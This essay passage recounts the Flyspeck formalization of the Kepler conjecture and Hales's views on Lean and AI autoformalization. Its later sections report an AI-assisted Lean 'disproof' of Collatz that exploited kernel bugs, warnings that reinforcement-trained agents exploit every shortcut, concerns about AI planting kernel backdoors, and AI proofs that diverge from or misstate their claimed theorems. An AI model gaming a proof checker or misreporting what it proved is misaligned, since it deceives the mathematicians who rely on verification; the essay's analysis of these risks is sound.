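$$\sum_{v} \frac{2.52-\|v\|}{0.52}\ \le\ 12.$$

A ball that touches the central one has weight 1, and the weight falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. In the face-centered cubic packing, each ball touches twelve others, so the weights add up to exactly 12. It is enough to consider at most 15 centers. The inequality implies that no more than twelve equal balls can touch another of the same size, and Hales has used it to settle two other open problems about packings.

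The 1998 proof used graphs drawn on a sphere. In the blueprint, Hales also replaced these with hypermaps, which Georges Gonthier had used in his formal proof of the four-color theorem. A hypermap represents a graph by a set of darts, one for each corner of each face, and three permutations of them. One permutation takes each dart to the next corner of its face, a second takes it to the next dart around its vertex, and a third exchanges darts at opposite ends of an edge. Planarity can then be checked without curves or topology, by counting the permutations' cycles and checking Euler's formula.

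The team revised the book and the formal proof together, so lemma numbers kept changing. Random seven-letter codes linked each lemma in the book to its formal counterpart. OUIJTWY, for instance, labels the identity that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to π/2.

Because of these changes, Flyspeck proves the Kepler conjecture without certifying the 1998 proof or its code, as the official account acknowledges.

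### Errors in the 1998 proof

The most serious error was found while the blueprint was being prepared, before anyone had formalized that part of the text. It concerned the "main estimate", the hardest part of the written proof. The graph around a ball divides a sphere into regions, and Hales had claimed that it was enough to treat regions bounded by a single simple polygon. A region may also contain a separate cluster of vertices. Hales eliminated this case by sliding the cluster rigidly until it came close enough to another vertex to be joined to it, which leaves the relevant scores unchanged. He had overlooked that a ball in the cluster might first hit a ball on the far side of an edge.

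The 2009 revision proves that this never happens. Suppose the colliding balls have centers v and w, exactly 2 apart. The edge between them must pass through the triangle formed by v, w and the center of the central ball. The proof has four cases, depending on how many edges pass through this triangle and whether they share an endpoint. If two edges with no common endpoint pass through, they cross the triangle at points less than 1.044 apart, because every crossing point is at least 1.2 from each corner. The minimum distances between the balls keep two such edges farther apart than that. The other cases also lead to contradictions, so the original claim was true, though its justification was incomplete.

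Hales and colleagues also list several pages of smaller corrections. Many are misprints, such as 0.2274 for 0.02274. A few required mathematical work. One lemma, for example, relied on a bound that did not follow from the theorem Hales had cited, and repairing it took a new geometric argument and further computer calculations. The team corrected hundreds of small errors during the project, none of which overturned the result.

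The old code was a separate problem. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson had written 137,000 lines of C, many of them duplicates. The programs changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each change affected all the floating-point arithmetic that followed. Hales had labeled his calculations, but some were still hard to find in the posted files. Sean McLaughlin began rewriting the code in 2004 so that a single program could run all of it.

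### What the formal theorem states

A packing is a set V of points in space, the centers of balls of radius 1, with no two points closer than 2. Let B(0, r) be the open ball of radius r around the origin. In ordinary notation, the theorem is that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for all r ≥ 1,

$$|V\cap B(0,r)|\ \le\ \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}}+c\,r^2.$$

The left side is the number of centers in the container. Call it N. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls fill a fraction N/r³ of the container, apart from those that stick out through its surface. Dividing the inequality by r³ gives

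$$\frac{N}{r^3}\ \le\ \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}+\frac{c}{r}.$$

As r grows, c/r tends to zero. The number of balls that stick out grows only as r², so they make no difference in the limit either. So no packing can have a density above π/√18, the density of the face-centered cubic packing.

Kepler wrote that "in no other arrangement could more pellets be stuffed into the same container". Taken literally, this can fail for a small container, where a different arrangement may fit better against the walls. The term cr² allows for such effects. The condition r ≥ 1 excludes tiny containers, which can hold one center even though r³ and r² are both close to zero. The constant may depend on V without affecting the result about density, because density is a limit for one packing at a time. Nadja Scharf later calculated, outside the formal proof, that c = 24,373 works for every packing.

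The team counted centers so that readers could understand the statement without a formal definition of volume. The theorem gives only the upper bound and does not identify the packings that reach it.

### The four parts of the proof

| Part | Proof assistant | Number of cases | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written mathematics | HOL Light | – | About 5 hours |
| Graph classification | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | A few hours |
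| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | More than 23,000 inequalities | About 5,000 processor-hours |

**The written mathematics.** The five-hour run checks that the Kepler conjecture follows if the three bodies of computation are correct. This part of the proof uses Harrison's libraries for geometry and analysis in n-dimensional space, which grew largely to meet Flyspeck's needs. One of his tools automates "without loss of generality" arguments. It picks convenient coordinates and uses a database of theorems to justify the choice.

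Bauer and Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java program, which builds up the tame graphs face by face, as equations in Isabelle's logic. They first proved that their version misses no tame graph, since a missing one could be a counterexample, then ran it and compared the output with the stored list. To keep the proof manageable, they used simpler rules for discarding graphs than the Java program had. Their version may also keep some graphs that are not tame, but these only add work at the next stage.

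Nipkow and Bauer's formalization reduced the original list of 5,128 graphs to 2,771 by removing duplicates and graphs that were not tame. The blueprint's new definition of tameness then raised the number to 18,762, and the search went through about two billion graphs to find them. The formalization also exposed a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The 1998 computation never executed the faulty code, but the bug caused an early draft of the blueprint to miss two graphs.

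**The linear programs.** For each graph, the team had to show that a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding a contradiction is hard, but checking one is easy. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

$$x-1.42y\le 3.15,\qquad x+y\le 6,\qquad x\ge 5,\qquad y\ge 0.$$

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. In Flyspeck, ordinary software searches for the multipliers, and HOL Light checks only the multiplication and addition. A mistake by the outside software can make the check fail but cannot produce a false proof. For about half the graphs, the first linear program had solutions, so software split the problem into cases until each case gave a contradiction.

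The proof uses nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in at most six variables, often the six edge lengths of a tetrahedron. Flyspeck proves them with interval arithmetic, as the 1998 proof did, but simple interval arithmetic gives poor bounds. For example, to show that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2, one could bound the two terms separately. This gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which includes negative numbers and so doesn't prove the inequality. A better method takes the value and slope at the midpoint and bounds how much the slope can change. This gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, which proves the inequality without subdividing the interval.

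Hales reworked the inequalities until ordinary floating-point code could check them in about ten hours. HOL Light is far slower because it proves the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem instead of using the processor's floating-point arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev made the formal computation feasible with a program that first searches informally for a good way to divide up each problem and for the lowest precision that suffices. HOL Light then checks only the division that worked, at that precision. The main run took less than a week on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014. A second run that October, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

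### What one still has to trust

Mark Adams, who managed the Hanoi group, audited the proof. He worked on the principle that "the auditor must assume malicious intent", because somebody under pressure to finish might deliberately exploit a flaw. An auditor therefore has to rerun the scripts, look for unapproved axioms, and check that the displayed symbols mean what they appear to mean.

The theorem's statement is the easiest part to check, but a wrong definition of "packing" or π would make the theorem worthless even if its proof were sound. The official account therefore includes another theorem that lists the properties the symbols should have. For example, it specifies π by the series π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, with a bound on the error after each term.

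To guard against a fault in HOL Light's kernel, Adams recorded the steps of the main part and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. According to Hales and colleagues, this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". However, the replay did not cover the three bodies of computation. The graph classification relies on Isabelle translating its equations into the programming language ML, running the resulting program and accepting the outcome as a theorem, so one has to trust the translation and the ML system as well as Isabelle's kernel.

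Hales calls the transfer of the graph classification from Isabelle to HOL Light "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". His team translated the statement of the classification by hand and gave it to HOL Light as an assumption, which HOL Light never checks. If the HOL Light definition of "tame" were accidentally looser than Isabelle's, the assumption would cover graphs that Isabelle had never examined. The team replies that the translation was rote work and that both systems read the list of graphs from the same master file. It also argues that the statement concerns only finitely many cases, so it could be expressed in propositional logic, where the two systems must agree. This last argument shows that a correctly translated statement is safe to transfer, but not that the translation is correct.

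Freek Wiedijk and Harrison began an automated translation in 2018. Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could then check the classification itself in about 3,000 hours. When Hales wrote his retrospective, nobody had yet compared the new definitions with the ones in the proof.

The nonlinear inequalities raise a similar issue on a smaller scale, because the team proved them in many parallel sessions of HOL Light and combined the results in a modified version of the program. This version accepts a theorem from another session only if its digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint covers the theorem and all the definitions and axioms behind it. The team used the modified version only for the final assembly, so an auditor has one small piece of extra code to inspect.

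Adams and Hales were criticizing their own project. Josef Urban, who reran all parts of the verification, also co-wrote the official account. An anonymous referee also repeated the whole verification, which is the closest thing to an outside check.

### A second-generation proof

Hales's other criticisms concern the quality of the work more than its correctness. The team proved most lemmas only in the form the Kepler proof needed, so others cannot easily reuse them. It also had to reconcile three slightly different libraries for lists. Hales most regrets the decision to define a plane graph as anything his enumeration algorithm from about 1993 could produce. To connect this definition with hypermaps, he had to verify his old Java code in HOL Light, after others had translated it into ML and then Isabelle. He calls this "a very unpleasant experience". In a new version, he would want software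 to generate the formal text directly from the written text, and he thinks further optimization could let the whole computation run on a single laptop.

Mathematicians have since completed sphere-packing proofs in Lean, but only for other dimensions. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Lean verified Maryna Viazovska's solution for dimension 8 in February 2026, with an AI model called Gauss doing the final stages. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) also reports the formalization of the dimension-24 proof. Morrison's problem page for Lean, *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, still marked the three-dimensional problem "Not yet solved" in June 2026. Lean's mathematical library then had no definition of packing density, no Voronoi cells and no interval arithmetic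 of the kind Solovyev had built for HOL Light.

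## Hales's public views on formal proof, Lean and AI

During the Flyspeck years, Hales also argued in print that mathematicians should let computers check their proofs. *Formal Proof* (2008) starts from the objection that computers often go wrong, with the example of a library patron who was charged $40 trillion for an overdue book because a scanner had read the barcode as the fine. Hales writes that programmers make about 1.5 errors per line as they type, and that roughly one error per hundred lines remains in the finished product. He answers that a proof assistant's soundness depends only on a small kernel, so bugs in the rest of the program cannot produce a false theorem.

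In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Hales (2013) discusses what he calls the cosmic ray argument, that stray particles can flip bits in a computer's memory and so make even a correct program fail. He estimates the effect for the calculation of the character table of the Lie group E₈, which needed 64 gigabytes of memory for 77 hours. At a typical rate of 1,000 errors per megabit per billion hours, about 40 bits would have flipped during the run. The concern is therefore realistic for large computations, but repeating the computation addresses it, because random errors are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer twice. Repetition doesn't help against a bug, which produces the same wrong answer every time. The Flyspeck team ran its longest computation twice to guard against random errors.

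In lecture slides from May 2019, *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking*, Hales gives a more general reason for confidence. A computer can represent mathematical objects exactly, but it can only approximate things in the physical world. The slides also contain the lines "Computers were once human" and "Referees were once human". People who did calculations for a living were called computers before machines took over the work, and Hales evidently expected machines to take over refereeing too.

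### Formal Abstracts

Formalizing one theorem took 20 work-years, so nobody could hope to formalize the whole literature by hand. Hales proposed a project called Formal Abstracts, which would formalize only the statements of theorems. Each published paper would get a short entry that states its main theorem in a proof assistant's language and links every term to a formal definition. He spoke about the idea at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in June 2017, in a talk titled "Big Conjectures" (Avigad, 2023, *Mathematics and the formal turn*).

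Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, was in the audience. He recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that somebody asked Hales which proof assistant he would use. Hales said Lean, which Buzzard had never heard of. Buzzard took it up, taught it to his students and became its best-known advocate among mathematicians. Hales had come across Lean two years earlier, in a seminar that Jeremy Avigad ran at Carnegie Mellon.

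On the project's website, Hales and his collaborators argued that much of what computers might do for mathematics depends on a machine-readable record of what theorems mean. They imagined a "Google Earth for mathematics", in which a user could zoom from a whole field down to one result. Such a record could also be used for machine learning. The 2019 slides refer to Cezary Kaliszyk, François Chollet and Christian Szegedy, who had turned HOL Light proofs, including parts of Flyspeck, into training data. Formal abstracts would have extended such data, at least for statements, from the few fields with formal proofs to all of mathematics.

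The project never got that far. Its website describes a "design phase", with some experiments and a base library in Lean, and says the group is not actively seeking contributions. Even without proofs, formal statements can take a lot of work, because each one needs all its definitions. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a recent example from Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures. A proposed entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's main library.

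### The 2018 review of Lean

Hales had chosen Lean for Formal Abstracts, but he also had criticisms of it. On September 18, 2018, he posted a review on his blog that makes the case for Lean and then gives a numbered list of its faults. The same day, in the discussion thread *Hales' review of Lean*, Buzzard (2018) asked Lean's users to respond to the criticisms.

Hales's first complaint was that Lean's kernel is bloated. Simon Hudon asked what he was comparing it with. HOL Light has a different logic, so comparing Lean's kernel with HOL Light's means little. Lean's developers had also removed several features that Coq, a related proof assistant, kept in its kernel. On the nForum, a discussion board for category theorists, one participant found the complaint unconvincing and said it would apply equally to every other proof assistant based on type theory.

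Hales also complained that each new version of Lean broke the libraries written for the last. Mario Carneiro, who maintained the main library, replied that its contributors had "morally" ported the old material by rewriting it. Chow (2020), in *Questions on proof assistants*, gave instability as the main reason for not having taken up Lean, since version 4 might address some of Hales's criticisms but break the libraries again. Lean's users eventually moved the whole library to version 4. Buzzard expected documentation to fix the steep learning curve, but admitted that Lean had taken "a year of my life" and that he was "still not very good at it".

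The complaints about algebraic structures met with more agreement. A mathematician moves between a ring and its additive group without comment, but Lean needs explicit instructions. One result was that the library treated monoids written with a plus sign and those written with a multiplication sign as different structures, and its developers had copied the theory of one to get the other. Another problem was "diamonds", in which an object inherits the same structure by two routes and Lean may fail to recognize that the results agree. Carneiro said there were workarounds but that nobody would get them right the first time. Patrick Massot agreed that several of these were real problems and had no idea how to solve them. Reid Barton, who had suffered most from one of them, knew of no proof assistant that handled it better.

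Some of the review was about Lean, and some was about the difficulty of formal mathematics in general. Hudon was tempted to dismiss its first complaint along with the rest, but that complaint became much more important eight years later.

### The October 2026 essay

On October 9, 2026, Terence Tao published on his blog a guest essay by Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its models, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Hales (2026) begins by saying that he values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

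He then argues that autoformalization, the translation of written mathematics into formal proof by AI, became a practical reality in 2026. These are his milestones:

| Date | Mathematics | Group | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem | Math Inc. | People had to step in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a standard topology textbook | Josef Urban | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
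| March 2026 | Sphere packing in dimension 24 | Math Inc. | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Large parts of 26 textbooks | Meta | – |
| September 4, 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 8, 2026 | Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force | OpenAI | Lean proof released with the announcement |

Hales compares these figures with those of his own project, Flyspeck, which produced about 500,000 lines in 20 work-years, or 25,000 lines per work-year. The Fermat project produced more than a million lines a day. Padding can't plausibly explain a gap this large, though line counts are a poor measure of mathematics. The dimension-24 proof, for example, lost more than half its length when people pruned it.

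Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib, Lean's main library, in 2017. It now has 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman's Mathematics Autoformalization Project, announced on September 8, aims to translate "all known math into formal code" and asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. A trillion lines would be 400,000 times the size of mathlib. Nobody will read that much code, so confidence in the proofs will depend entirely on the program that checks them.

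Hales therefore asks whether Lean is reliable, and starts with its logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Mathematicians found two ways to avoid this contradiction. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory rule out the set. Type theory, which Russell introduced, gives every object a type and makes the paradoxical definition a syntax error. Lean uses a version of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

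Most mathematicians think in terms of set theory, and Hales reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate such a type theory back into set theory with added axioms that inaccessible cardinals exist. These cardinals are infinities too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. Work by Werner and Carneiro implies that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is.

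That alone would still allow the two systems to prove different theorems. Later the same month, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic. This is the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, and it can express a great deal of ordinary mathematics.

These theorems are about Lean's logic on paper, and a program can implement a sound logic badly. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?", 2026), a Chinese press article, reports that Hales asks how anyone could show that AI, which has already scanned Lean's kernel for bugs, left no hidden flaw or even a backdoor while scanning or repairing it. That article's paraphrase is the only source for this attribution.

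The question would fit his earlier interests. In "The NSA Back Door to NIST" (*Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, 2014), Hales explained the mathematics of a suspected backdoor in a US government standard for generating random numbers. The standard fixes two points P and Q on an elliptic curve. At each step, the generator takes a secret number r and derives its output from rQ and its next internal state from rP. Anyone who knows a number e with P = eQ can multiply the output point by e to get rP, and so predict all later output. Studying P and Q does not reveal whether anyone knows e. Lean's kernel is more open to inspection, since one can try to prove from its code that it accepts only valid proofs.

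### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

An incident in July 2026 illustrates such a flaw. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. He calls this a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. The missing check made it possible to get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan isolated the fault on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour after the bug report.

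An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda did make the check that the kernel had skipped, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The disproof exploited both this bug and the kernel's. Kumar thinks it is a coincidence that the disproof appeared so soon after nanoda's bug was reported, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

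Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also fails to start. He prefers the design of Isabelle and HOL Light, whose small kernels need no stored proofs. His view is close to Hales's 2018 complaint, and the bug was indeed in a kind of definition that HOL Light's kernel doesn't handle.

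Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in security to search Lean's kernel, and that it had found several more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, which answered Paulson's point about checkers. Hales reportedly worries about this kind of situation, in which an AI company's system examines the program that checks AI proofs. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut", so a bug that no human user would have met can now matter. Mark Adams had audited Flyspeck on the assumption of malicious intent, which seemed extreme for a project run by colleagues but is now the sensible starting point.

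Lean's developers responded with more kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced on October 15 that Lean comes with four kernels besides the official one, and that a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and also proved it consistent by showing that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Such a proof is the best available reply to the question about hidden flaws because, if the proof is right, the checking algorithm has no such flaw, no matter who wrote the code or why.

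Some trust is still needed, because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, and a bug there could in principle have let a bad proof through. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and it does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against a compiler bug, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A flaw would now have to get past several kernels and two compilers to do damage. But the extra kernels cannot yet handle the largest projects, which nobody can read.

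### Correct statements and understood proofs

Even a perfect kernel would not show that a formal theorem means what its authors say it does. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement but that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

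Long definitions make the problem harder. The AI company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026, and the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who had checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the theorem false. Formal Abstracts was meant to organize this work on definitions, and AI has made it more urgent by making proofs easy to produce.

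Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blowup does not correspond to its written proof. An AI system that has to produce a proof that Lean accepts can change the argument along the way. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, which needs only one correct proof, but it means that the Lean check does not certify the written proof. Flyspeck likewise did not certify the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, but Hales's team changed the argument deliberately and published a book explaining the new one.

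Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT and a coauthor of the dimension-24 proof on Hales's list, cares most about such explanation. He wrote for Tao's blog three weeks before Hales did. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that the goal of mathematics is understanding rather than answers, though answers are useful. He considers even a correct solution "barely progress at all" if it is impenetrable. Cohn finds that AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which leaves people with the unpleasant and poorly rewarded work of making sense of those solutions.

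Hales gives more priority to reliability, which a proof can have even if nobody understands it. But Flyspeck gives Cohn's view some support, because the labor of formalizing by hand gave Hales a reason to simplify the mathematics first. Autoformalization removes that incentive, since a system that can write a million lines a day can formalize a proof without simplifying it.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go much further than Cohn. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. They now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" that will use up the limited human attention this process depends on. Their concern about attention is reasonable, but the Kepler conjecture is a difficult case for their remedy, because twelve referees spent years on the 1998 proof and still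 could not certify it.
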